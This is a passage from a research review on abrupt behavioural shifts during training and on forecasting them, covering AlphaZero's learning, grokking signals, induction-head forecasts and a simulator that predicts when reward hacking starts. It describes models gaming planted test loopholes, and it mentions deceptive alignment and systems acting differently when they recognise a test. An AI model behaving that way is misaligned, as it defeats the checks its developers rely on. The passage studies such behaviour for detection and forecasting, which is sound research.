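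Many concepts became easier to read from the network at around step 32,000. For Stockfish's overall evaluation of a position, the probe's score was very low at first, started to rise substantially after step 16,000 and levelled off at step 128,000. A second training run gave very similar results. A successful probe shows that the network contains information about a concept, but not that it uses that information. McGrath and colleagues partly addressed this by predicting AlphaZero's own evaluations from the concepts. The number and type of pieces began to matter in these predictions at about step 16,000, and king safety and mobility from about step 32,000.

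The opening moves changed faster. For about 25,000 steps, the network gave all 20 possible first moves roughly equal probability. Within about 10,000 more steps, or 1% of the run, it learned that the king's pawn opening, 1. e4, was a sensible move. Between steps 25,000 and 60,000, the combined share of four standard replies to 1. e4 rose from about 20% to 80%. McGrath and colleagues expect that the change would start at a different step if the system refreshed the networks that generate its practice games more or less often than every 1,000 steps.

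The random seed affected what the network learned more than when it learned it. In one well-known position from the Ruy Lopez opening, two of four runs ended with about 90% probability on the knight move known as the Berlin defence. The other two gave it less than 8% and preferred a pawn move. A test for the Berlin defence alone would have found a major change in half the runs, though chess theorists consider the two replies about equally good.

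AlphaZero's strength was also rising quickly at this time. In games from sharp, tactical openings, the step-64,000 version was 365 Elo points stronger than the step-32,000 version, and the step-128,000 version was another 152 points stronger. That is about 11 points per 1,000 steps in the first interval and 2.4 in the second, so the new openings and concepts appeared during or just before a steep part of the rating curve. These three ratings cannot show whether the curve also bent at step 25,000, when the openings began to change.

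### Training each checkpoint a little further

Outside researchers can do this kind of work on language models only if the developer publishes intermediate checkpoints, as the developers of Pythia and OLMo have done. Niu and colleagues followed models through the Pythia checkpoints and found that the models learned to continue patterns of common tokens earlier than patterns of rare ones.

In *Probe with Participation Trophies*, Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested how much 37 checkpoints of a 7-billion-parameter OLMo-2 model could still learn. They trained each checkpoint for 500 steps on arithmetic word problems, once with rewards for correct answers and once with rewards decided by a coin toss. They repeated this with several seeds and tested every resulting model on the same 200 unseen problems.

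After 34 billion tokens of training, neither correct nor random rewards helped much, and the average gain was about half a percentage point. By the end of the main training phase, at 3,896 billion tokens, the model still solved only 2.5% of the problems, but correct rewards now raised its score by 79.5 points on average and random rewards by 4.3. After 5 billion tokens of the next phase, random rewards added 26.8 points on average, mostly because four of the eight runs ended between 59% and 77.5%.

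It is surprising that random rewards help. The method compares four answers to the same question and makes the rewarded ones more likely. Mao and colleagues prove that with coin-toss rewards these changes average out to zero, at least in the basic form of the method. Individual runs still drift, and Mao and colleagues suggest that some of this drift makes useful steps more reliable if the model can already produce them. In one experiment, they trained the checkpoints on either side of the phase change on identical answers with identical random rewards. When the earlier checkpoint had written the answers, the later one reached 80% in its best run and the earlier one 9.5%. The difference must therefore come from the checkpoints rather than the quality of the answers.

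Checkpoints with the same low score on an ordinary test can differ greatly in how much they would improve with a little more training. Two OLMo-2 checkpoints each scored 3.5%, but after training with correct rewards, the best run from one reached 8.5% and the best run from the other reached 55%.

The timing also depended on the task. At 462 billion tokens, training with correct rewards already brought the model to 97.5% on questions about invented people and cities, but only 8.5% on arithmetic. On programming problems, gains from correct and random rewards first appeared together in the later phase.

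The evidence for the third stage is weaker than for the other two. Across the 12 checkpoints in the later phase, the average effect of random rewards ranged from a loss of 11.8 points to a gain of 26.8, and exceeded 10 points at only three. That phase also introduced new training data, including school-level maths problems, so the change may reflect the data rather than a natural stage of learning. Some of the graphs show the best run for each checkpoint, which favours random rewards because they had up to eight runs while correct rewards had at most four. If one run in ten succeeds, the chance of at least one success is 57% with eight runs but only 34% with four.

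### How often to test, and with how many samples

A change that takes less time than the gap between checkpoints looks instantaneous. If a change takes w steps and checkpoints are g steps apart, where g is larger than w, the chance that a checkpoint falls within the change is w/g. AlphaZero's adoption of 1. e4 took about 10,000 steps, so checkpoints every 1,000 steps would give about ten measurements during the change. With checkpoints every 50,000 steps, the chance of getting any would be one in five.

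An evaluator who draws 1,000 independent samples has about a 90% chance of missing a behaviour that occurs once in 10,000 attempts. If a behaviour never appears in n samples, its true rate is probably below about 3/n (with 95% confidence), so 1,000 samples without it rule out only rates above about 0.3%. The evaluator would need about 30,000 samples for a 95% chance of seeing the one-in-10,000 behaviour at least once.

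Sampling is not always necessary. McGrath and colleagues read the probability of each opening move directly from the network, so they could have tracked a move from when its probability was only 0.01%, without playing any games. This works for a single move or a short, fixed answer, but not for a strategy that an agent could carry out in thousands of different ways.

Running fifty tests on each of Pythia's 154 checkpoints, with 1,000 samples per test, requires 7.7 million answers for one model, and 30,000 samples per test would require 231 million. An evaluator who only wants to date a change after the run can test the middle checkpoint, then the middle of whichever half must contain the change, and so on, which takes about eight tests for 154 checkpoints. But this assumes that a behaviour stays once it appears. The hide-and-seek agents' skill at counting disappeared after the first stage,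 and AlphaZero quickly took up a particular second move for White and dropped it almost as quickly.

More tests also mean more false positives. Running fifty tests on 153 pairs of neighbouring checkpoints gives 7,650 comparisons. If the model's behaviour never changed and each comparison had a 5% false-positive rate, about 380 would look significant. The usual remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% by the number of comparisons, which makes the tests less sensitive. For a behaviour that occurs in 10% of 1,000 samples, the smallest detectable change rises from about 2.6 percentage points to about 6.

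A better option, if the checkpoints are still available, is to repeat only the comparisons that looked significant, with fresh samples. Of the 380 false positives, about 19 would pass a second round and about one would pass a third. Each repeated comparison needs samples from two checkpoints, so the extra rounds increase the total number of samples by only about 10%. However, a small real change may also fail one of the extra rounds.

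### Changes that nobody thought to test for

A fixed suite of tests can detect only behaviour its designers thought of. Box-riding surprised the OpenAI team, so nobody there would have written a test for it. McGrath and colleagues acknowledge that they may miss anything not on their list of human concepts. A system may also behave differently when it recognises a test, as Charles Ofria's digital organisms did. Barez and colleagues warn that standard behavioural safety measures are not robust to deceptive alignment, in which a model only appears to have the goals its developers intended.

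One response is to record many simple statistics without deciding in advance what to look for. DeepMind counted AlphaStar's units, and OpenAI measured object movement, though box-riding barely affected OpenAI's figures. AlphaZero's table of first-move probabilities worked better because it covered all 20 legal first moves in chess, including whichever ones the network came to prefer. This is harder in most environments, which have more options to list.

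Evaluators can also compare two checkpoints directly and look for any difference. McGrath and colleagues gave Vladimir Kramnik, a former world chess champion, 100 games from each of three pairings of early versions of AlphaZero, before he had seen their other results. He easily found recurring themes. The version from step 32,000 understood the value of pieces much better than the one from step 16,000, and the later versions were better at judging attacks on the king. This broadly matched the order in which concepts had begun to affect AlphaZero's evaluations. However, McGrath and colleagues report no control pairing of two equally trained versions, which would have shown how often an expert finds themes where there is no difference.

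Kramnik also suggested that AlphaZero learned tactics before long-term planning. McGrath and colleagues tested this by having each pair of versions play 1,000 games from tactical openings and 1,000 from quieter ones. The later version's advantage was larger in the tactical games, by 22 Elo points in one comparison and 29 in the other. If the games were independent, the standard errors of these differences would be about 18 and 12 points, so only the second difference is hard to explain by chance. McGrath and colleagues call the evidence circumstantial.

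A computer could search for differences between checkpoints without a list of concepts. McGrath and colleagues searched the fully trained AlphaZero without such a list by splitting each layer's activity into 36 recurring patterns, for a total of 720. Some clearly represented possible moves and threats, but most of those in the later layers remained unexplained. Comparing checkpoints this way would also require matching each pattern to its counterpart in the next checkpoint.

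For games, evaluators can train a new opponent against a frozen checkpoint. The opponent is rewarded only for winning, so evaluators don't need to list weaknesses in advance. This approach has the best evidence of finding something nobody expected, because it exposed KataGo's weakness to ring-shaped groups, which ratings had not shown. But failing to find a weakness is only weak evidence that none exists. AlphaStar's exploiters, for example, may have stopped finding weaknesses because they could no longer catch up with the main agents.

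Training new opponents also takes a lot of compute, because every checkpoint needs its own training run. Mao and colleagues' method has the same drawback for language models, and their main scan of one model on three tasks took 636 short runs. An evaluator could reduce the compute by training new opponents only at widely spaced checkpoints. If an opponent finds a weakness, the evaluator can replay the same attack against all the saved versions to see when it first worked.

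## Forecasts of sudden change, scored in advance

Evaluators can use saved checkpoints to date a change after it has begun. A forecast has to come before the change, and its value depends on how often it is right, how much warning it gives and how often it is a false alarm. Ecologists studied such forecasts before machine-learning researchers did, because lakes and fisheries can also stay much the same for years and then change quickly.

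### Slow recovery before a tipping point

A *tipping point* is a threshold beyond which a system shifts to a different state. Scheffer, Bascompte and colleagues (2009), in *Early-warning signals for critical transitions*, suggested that ecosystems, financial markets and the climate may give similar warnings as they approach one. Most of the proposed warnings rely on *critical slowing down*. As a system nears a tipping point, the forces that return it to its usual state weaken, so it recovers from small disturbances more and more slowly.

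A simple model shows the effect. Let x be the system's distance from its usual state:

x(t+1) = φ × x(t) + noise

Here φ is the share of a disturbance that remains after one step. If the noise is independent at each step, the variance of x is the variance of the noise divided by 1 − φ². The *autocorrelation*, the correlation between x at one step and x at the next, is φ.

| φ | Steps until half of a disturbance is gone | Variance of x, relative to the noise |
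|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 1.3 |
| 0.9 | 6.6 | 5.3 |
| 0.99 | 69 | 50 |

The noise is the same in all three rows, but the variance grows because each disturbance lasts longer and adds to the ones that follow. An observer who sees variance and autocorrelation rise together could therefore suspect a tipping point without knowing what is weakening the system.

The rise in variance is hardest to measure when it matters most. At φ = 0.9, 1,000 consecutive measurements estimate the variance about as precisely as 105 independent ones, with a standard error of about 14%. At φ = 0.99, they are equivalent to only about 10 independent measurements, and the standard error is about 45%.

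Lei Dai and colleagues tested the idea in 2012 with laboratory populations of yeast. *Dynamics of a producer-parasite ecosystem on the brink of collapse* (2013) explains that yeast living on sucrose must first break it down into simpler sugars, which neighbouring cells can also eat. A dense population therefore feeds itself better than a sparse one, and a population that becomes too sparse collapses. *Network resilience* (2020), a review, reports that indicators based on slow recovery gave good warning of collapse in yeast. Theorists had also proposed skewness, a measure of how lopsided the fluctuations are, but it did not give good warning.

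Averaging can remove the warning signal. When researchers completely mixed ten yeast populations every day, variation hardly increased before the tipping point. For populations spread out in space, the review recommends measuring the distance from a damaged patch at which the population has recovered, because this distance grows substantially before a collapse.

### How often the warnings are wrong

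Researchers had mostly tested these indicators on systems they already knew were heading for collapse, so they had little idea how often the indicators also rose in stable systems. Boettiger and Hastings (2012), in *Quantifying Limits to Detection of Early Warning for Critical Transitions*, measured this for a simulated population, a laboratory population of water fleas that experimenters had pushed towards a crash, and an ice-core record of the start of a glaciation.

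They fitted two models to each series of measurements, one with constant stability and one whose stability declined steadily. They then simulated 500 new series from each model and checked how well different indicators could tell the two sets apart. One indicator was a rising trend in variance, and the other was a *likelihood ratio*, which compares how well the two models explain the whole series.

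| Data | Measurements | Crashes caught by variance | Crashes caught by likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated population | 40 | 25% | 61% |
| Water fleas | 16 | 5.0% | 34% |
| Glaciation | 121 | 5.4% | 100% |

These figures are for a false-alarm rate of 5% in stable series. An alarm that went off at random at that rate would also catch 5% of crashes, so the variance trend was useless on the two real data sets. Catching 90% of crashes would have meant false alarms in 81% of stable water-flea series and 93% of stable glaciation series.

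The comparison favours the indicators because Boettiger and Hastings generated the data from models that match the theory. The likelihood ratio has a further advantage because it uses the same two models that produced the data. Real systems may not behave like either model. A later review, *Early warning signals of infectious disease transitions*, concludes that indicators typically do well for some systems and poorly for others.

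Boettiger and Hastings also list three kinds of sudden change that should give no warning of this type. A large outside shock or a chance fluctuation can push a stable system over the threshold, or conditions can change too fast for a trend to appear.

### Why a discovery need not announce itself

Many shifts in learning systems resemble those caused by chance fluctuations. Critical slowing down happens when the current state loses its stability, but an agent can also change because it finds a better behaviour while its old one remains just as stable. Box-riding in hide-and-seek may have been such a discovery.

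If a run has a 1 in 1,000 chance of making such a discovery at each update, the average wait is 1,000 updates. A run that has already gone 900 updates without the discovery still has an average wait of 1,000 more. Its reward depends on how it plays now, so changes in the reward can't be used to predict when the discovery will come.

A sudden shift can give a warning if it depends on something that changes gradually. Suppose an agent tries a trick at random in one attempt in 100,000, and each update multiplies the odds of the trick by e^s, as in the growth formula for rare behaviours. While the trick loses, s is negative and training keeps removing it. If the opponents slowly change so that the trick loses by less, s rises towards zero. The trick makes up about 0.0025% of attempts at s = −0.5, 0.01% at −0.1 and 0.1% at −0.01. Each update multiplies its odds by 0.61, 0.90 and 0.99 respectively,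 close to the three values of φ in the table of variances.

This trick would become forty times more common before it paid off at all, but only someone who was counting it would notice.

### Signals in learning systems

Several groups have looked for general warning signs of grokking, the delayed jump in accuracy on unseen examples. In *Predicting Grokking Long Before it Happens*, Notsawo, Zhou and colleagues (2023) trained small transformers on arithmetic modulo 97 with many combinations of learning rate and weight decay. They removed the slow trend from the training loss, measured how strongly it oscillated in the first 400 steps, and compared this with accuracy on unseen examples after 10,000 steps. The settings that produced strong early oscillation were broadly those under which the models later generalised.

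In one run by Notsawo and colleagues, the network had memorised its examples before step 300 and generalised at around step 7,000, so a signal at step 400 would have come more than 6,000 steps ahead. The signal indicates whether a network will generalise, but not when. They show the match between the signal and generalisation as two similar-looking maps and give no false-alarm rate. They also note that large learning rates can increase the oscillation without leading to grokking.

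They also compared different settings rather than repeated runs of one setting, which can be misleading. *Phase Transition Frequency as a Training-Time Predictor of Test Accuracy in ResNets* (Jithendrakumar, 2026) counted jumps in how well image networks separated their classes during training. Networks with fewer jumps were more accurate, with a correlation of −0.84 on one standard set of images and −0.87 on another. Most of this correlation reflected the design of the network, since one design had both the fewest jumps and the highest accuracy. Among networks of the same design, the correlations were +0.04 and −0.26, neither statistically significant.

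*Early-Warning Signals of Grokking via Loss-Landscape Geometry* (2026) includes control runs that never grok. It plots each run by two internal measurements, one of which shows how much a single pattern dominates the others. Runs that grokked moved across this plot, while the controls stayed where they started. However, the controls had no weight decay, a difference known before training began. A harder test would compare runs with identical settings, some of which grok and some of which don't.

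*Feature Lottery?* (Yang, 2026), a bifurcation study, illustrates the problem. Its indicator needs no labels or test questions. It fits a set of movable centres to the network's internal states and calculates when these centres, which initially coincide, should separate. Separation would mean that the states had begun to form groups. In 15 grokking runs, the indicator crossed its threshold between steps 34 and 60. In the main setting, the test score rose at around step 8,900, so the indicator appears to lead by thousands of steps.

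But the indicator also crossed in every run that failed to grok within 50,000 steps, which were the three without weight decay. It didn't predict the timing either. Runs with a weight decay of 1.0 and 0.3 crossed at steps 37 and 36 on average, but grokked at about 8,900 and 38,150. Yang presents the crossing as the point where grokking becomes possible and uses weight decay to estimate the wait. Halving the weight decay made the wait about 2.3 times as long. This regularity is useful, but it relies on a setting the researcher chose and can be applied without the indicator.

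Yang's other lead times come from image networks trained for 50 epochs. When Yang removed one safeguard against collapse, the indicator diverged from that of a healthy run at epoch 2, eight epochs before the accuracy did, and the run ended at about 25% accuracy, compared with 55% for the healthy run. The indicator also diverged at epoch 2 in a run with smaller batches of images, but that run ended at about 70%. An observer could have known at epoch 2 that a run was different, but not whether it would end up better or worse. Yang trained one seed per condition and chose the thresholds after seeing the results, and says that a proper analysis of detection times and false alarms would need more seeds.

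### Rules for scoring a warning

Howe (2026), in *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, says that earlier work on early warnings never scored them as forecasts. One example is a 2026 study in which Max Hennick and Guillaume Corlouer derived spectral indicators, which summarise the characteristic values of a matrix, and tested them in four settings with sudden transitions. Howe says the study reported no lead time, false-alarm rate or comparison with a simpler method.

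Howe's own rules start with a fixed definition of the event, such as the first time a score passes a stated value. The forecaster sees only the measurements up to the present and may raise one alarm per run. Lead time is the number of steps from the alarm to the event, and an alarm after the event gets no credit. The false-alarm rate is the share of *negatives* (runs in which the event never happens) that raise an alarm. The alarm's threshold must be set on separate runs from those used for scoring, and each group must include at least five negatives.

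A run may lack the event only because training stopped too soon, so an alarm in that run might have been right. Howe therefore also created negative runs by removing something the ability needs in order to develop.

The rules also require separate scores for how well each forecast ranks the runs by event time and how much lead time it gives. An alarm that goes off at the moment of change would rank the runs perfectly but leave no time to act.

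### Forecasting induction heads

Howe applied the rules to induction heads, which let a transformer copy from earlier text. Induction heads rely on a previous-token head, which records the token before each position, so this natural precursor is half of the copying mechanism.

Howe trained 30 two-layer transformers on an artificial language, with identical settings but different seeds. The event to be forecast was the training step at which seeing a sequence repeated lowered a model's loss by at least 2 nats in two consecutive tests. A drop of 2 nats corresponds to giving the right token about 7.4 times as much probability. The alarm went off when a score for the previous-token head reached 0.10.

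All 30 models learned to copy between steps 5,650 and 7,400. The table compares the precursor with an alarm based on the training loss. Howe chose the threshold in hindsight to make the alarm perform as well as possible.

| Alarm | Rank correlation with event time | Median lead |
|---|---|---|
| Previous-token head | 0.977 | 975 steps |
| Training loss | 0.977 | 50 steps |

A rank correlation of 1 means that the alarms came in the same order as the events. By that measure the two alarms are equally good, but the loss alarm went off after the change had begun, and in at least one run it was 25 steps late. Howe had registered rank correlation as the only test for comparing the precursor with the loss, and reports that the precursor failed it.

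Howe used 15 of the seeds to convert the alarm into a predicted range 300 steps wide, and the event fell within that range in all 15 other seeds. This is a gain, although smaller than the correlation suggests. Someone who had already trained a few models with these settings could have guessed step 6,500 before a new run began and been wrong by at most about 900 steps. The precursor narrowed the window from 1,750 steps to 300.

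As negative cases, Howe trained ten models on the same language without repeated passages, so that learning to copy would not help, and five models with a single layer, which cannot form induction heads. None of the fifteen models triggered an alarm.

### Blind tests and a trap

Howe then fixed the rule, recorded it publicly and trained new models that had not been used to set it. The first test used wider networks and text with less repetition. The event fell in the predicted range in 10 of 10 runs, and Howe had required 7. The second test used a new artificial language, and the event fell in the range in 9 of 10 runs. Each test also included three negatives, none of which triggered an alarm.

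Howe next tried to break the rule by building a language in which the previous token helps to predict the next one, whether or not anything is repeated. Previous-token heads are useful to a model trained on this language even if it can never learn to copy. Howe trained ten such models, and the alarm went off in all ten, between steps 650 and 4,400.

The fix was to require two signs in the same test, the previous-token head and an early rise in the copying score. Neither sign was reliable alone, since the copying score also gave two false alarms. Howe wrote down the combined rule before training these models. It raised no alarm in the ten blocked runs in the trap language. In the ten runs that learned to copy, the alarms came in the order in which the runs learned, with a median lead of 1,900 steps.

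The alarm's timing was also less general than it had seemed. Halving the learning rate made the gap between alarm and event 2.27 times as long, and halving the batch size made it 2.35 times as long, so a forecast of "975 steps from now" would have failed. Across 80 runs, however, the alarm tended to come about 84% of the way to the event. Howe replaced the fixed gap with a multiple, predicting that the event would come between 1.11 and 1.36 times the step of the alarm. In a third blind test, with a new learning rate, all 5 predicted ranges were correct.

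The new ranges are much wider. An alarm at step 5,500 predicts an event between steps 6,105 and 7,480, a range almost as wide as the full spread in the original 30 runs. Getting five out of five is therefore weaker support for the method than the earlier tests were. Howe has no explanation for the 84%, and says it may vary with the network or the ability.

### Signals that failed, and how far the result goes

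Howe's study also reports on 466 grokking runs, in which several promising signals failed. In normal runs on images of handwritten digits, the overall size of the network's weights predicted when grokking would come. When an intervention held that size fixed, its median lead time as a predictor fell to zero. A forecaster that combined several signals gave a median lead of 10,400 steps with no false alarms on ordinary runs, but it failed in the same way because the intervention disturbed the signals that suppressed its false alarms.

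On arithmetic tasks, no forecaster could keep its false-alarm rate below 5%. Some networks had built the right internal structure but never generalised, and they showed more signs of progress than the networks that were about to generalise.

The failure most relevant to spectral indicators involved a signal that needed no labels. It had a lead of 34,200 steps in validation, but then gave false alarms on fresh negatives. Howe concluded that it had mostly detected the interventions used to speed up or delay grokking, rather than grokking itself.

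Reporting these failures makes the successes more credible, but the study has one author and tests one ability in networks small enough to train on a single consumer graphics card. The predictions were registered in a public repository that Howe controls, where time stamps show the order of events, rather than with an independent body. The only evidence on false alarms is 33 manufactured negatives, on which the correct rule raised no alarm. Even if those runs were representative, the true false-alarm rate could be as high as about 9%.

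Howe also tested published checkpoints of seven larger models from the Pythia, OLMo and OLMo-2 families, and in all seven the previous-token head appeared before copying did. In OLMo-2, the head had formed after 1 billion tokens, when repetition in the text did not yet improve the model's predictions. These models can confirm the order of the two changes but cannot test a forecast for individual runs, because all five Pythia models learned to copy at the same checkpoint and there is only one run of each.

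### Simulating reward hacking before training

Howe's alarm works only during a run. Deng and colleagues, whose 325 runs showed how much the start of reward hacking varies, tried to forecast before a run when hacking would start. Their simulator, SimHack, tracks only the chances that an answer to each programming problem in the training set will be correct, a hack or something else. It does not model the network's billions of parameters.

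The researchers first measure these chances by sampling answers from the model before training. The simulator then repeats three steps:

1. It takes the next problems in the planned training order and draws a random set of answers to each, according to the current chances.
2. It scores each answer against the others for the same problem, as the real training method does.
3. It updates the chances for all the problems, including those that were not in the batch.

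For hacks and correct answers on each problem, the simulator stores an *offset*, which is how far training has moved the log-odds of that behaviour from their starting value. Leaving out a smoothing term, the update is

new offset = (1 + ηA) × old offset + ηb

where η is the learning rate, and A and b depend on the answers just drawn. The term b adds the direct push from those answers, including hacks on other problems, and A strengthens or weakens a change that has already begun. A and b come from a table of influences between problems, which Deng and colleagues fitted to real training runs.

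Suppose hacks start out a thousand times rarer than failures and ηb is 0.05. If A is zero, the log-odds rise in a straight line, and hacks become as common as failures after about 138 updates. If ηA is 0.01, each change makes the next one larger, and it takes about 87 updates. The growth formula for rare behaviours assumes that A is zero and b is constant. In the simulator, A and b vary randomly from step to step, so repeated simulations give a range of dates.

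### How well the simulator did

The runs cover 33 training recipes, each a combination of model, order of problems, learning rate and number of answers per problem. For the main test, the researchers fitted the simulator to ten runs of a 0.6-billion-parameter model. They then forecast the results of eight recipes for a 4-billion-parameter model, and checked the forecasts by training that model ten times with each recipe. They again defined onset as the point when at least half the answers were hacks.

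The simulator was compared with a demanding alternative, which was to train the large model five times with the recipe and use the median onset of those runs to predict onset in the other five.

| Method | Average error in median onset | Rank correlation across recipes |
|---|---|---|
| Five real runs of the same recipe | 23.5% | 0.67 |
| SimHack | 11.3% | 0.85 |

A simulation could forecast onset better than real runs because onset varies so much between repeated runs that five are a poor guide to the next five. The ten small runs used about 133 hours of processor time, less than three runs of the larger model. The forecast also needs a good estimate of how often the large model hacks before training. To get one, the researchers drew 1,024 answers to each of 992 problems, or about a million answers, equal to the output of 17 average training runs.

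The 11.3% error includes one recipe, with a lower learning rate, on which both methods had an error of exactly zero. Deng and colleagues record the last step as the onset for any run that never reaches onset, so hacking probably never took over in these runs. Without this recipe the errors are 12.9% and 26.9%, so the comparison is much the same. The rank correlation of 0.85 is less certain, because with eight recipes the true value could be anywhere from about 0.3 to nearly 1.

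A cautious developer would care most about the earliest likely onset. Deng and colleagues also forecast the step by which hacking would have taken over a fifth of runs. The simulator's error score on this forecast was 0.079, barely better than the 0.083 from five real runs, and the simulator did worse on three of the eight recipes.

### Choosing the order of the problems

The researchers also used SimHack to choose a *curriculum*, the order in which the model meets the problems. They designed orderings by hand, picked the four that looked most promising in simulation, and trained with them. Hacking took over 96.6% later on average than with four standard orderings, such as random or easiest first. Before hacking took over, the model also solved 4.7% more problems honestly, in relative terms.

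This is the only forecast of its kind that anyone has used to change what happened next, and the delay in onset was large. It is unclear how much of the delay was due to the simulator, because Deng and colleagues didn't train with the designs it rejected. The hand-made orderings might have done well anyway. A later onset also helps only if the developer stops training before it.

The simulator's estimates of b also show which problems spread hacking most to others. In one set of tasks, the three most influential problems all had answers that took shortcuts, such as listing the expected outputs for a few inputs. A developer could inspect or remove such problems before training.

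### What each forecaster already knew

Deng and colleagues planted both loopholes themselves. In one, the instructions mentioned a test function without showing it, so a model could pass by writing its own. In the other, a model could pass by satisfying only the few examples printed in the problem. They also wrote the detectors that labelled answers as hacks. All eight recipes in the main test used the loophole with the hidden test function, as did the ten runs behind the forecast.

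| Forecast | What had to be known beforehand | Runs without the change |
|---|---|---|
| Notsawo and colleagues, from early oscillation | The task, and results for a range of settings | Settings that had not generalised by step 10,000 |
| Yang, from the network's internal states | For the timing, the effect of weight decay | Three, and the signal appeared in all of them |
| Howe, from the previous-token head | The ability, its precursor and the usual gap between them | 33, with no false alarms after the repair |
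| Deng and colleagues, by simulation | The loophole, a detector for it and ten smaller runs | Probably one recipe |

The forecasts that did well when tested used the most prior knowledge. The same was true of forecasts across model size, where researchers predicted scores on tests they had already chosen, and of the bacteria, where researchers could forecast their fitness but not their use of citrate.

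Neither Howe nor Deng and colleagues report an independent replication. Howe has released the runs and code, and the hardware is cheap, so repeating the work would be easy. Deng and colleagues plan to release their runs, which took about 9,000 hours of processor time.

### Behaviour that nobody has named

Unless researchers have named a behaviour, they cannot date its appearance, count how often it occurs or block the ability in a control run. The simulator has the same difficulty when a hack never appears in the 1,024 answers to a problem. The log-odds of zero are undefined, so Deng and colleagues set the hack's starting probability to a small positive number, and the forecast for that problem then depends partly on their choice.

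To identify behaviours to forecast, a developer could train several small models with the planned recipe, look through what they learn, and build detectors for anything unwelcome before training the large model. Deng and colleagues' results suggest that the timing of a change can carry over from a model about a seventh of the size. But a larger model may learn a behaviour that the small ones never do, as the larger networks did in the highway simulation by Pan's group.

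A forecaster could also estimate how likely unseen behaviour is without specifying it. Statisticians use the Good–Turing method to estimate how much of a population belongs to species missing from their sample. Suppose an evaluator sorts 10,000 attempts by strategy and finds 12 strategies that appear exactly once. The chance that the next attempt uses an unseen strategy is then about 12 in 10,000. If this figure rises between checkpoints, the agent is trying more new things, and a discovery becomes more likely.

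The estimate depends on how finely the evaluator divides up the strategies, and it doesn't show which new strategy will win and spread. Nobody has scored it as a warning of qualitative shifts. Howe's rules would allow such a test if someone ran many seeds of an environment like hide-and-seek, where some runs reach the later strategies and others stop short.
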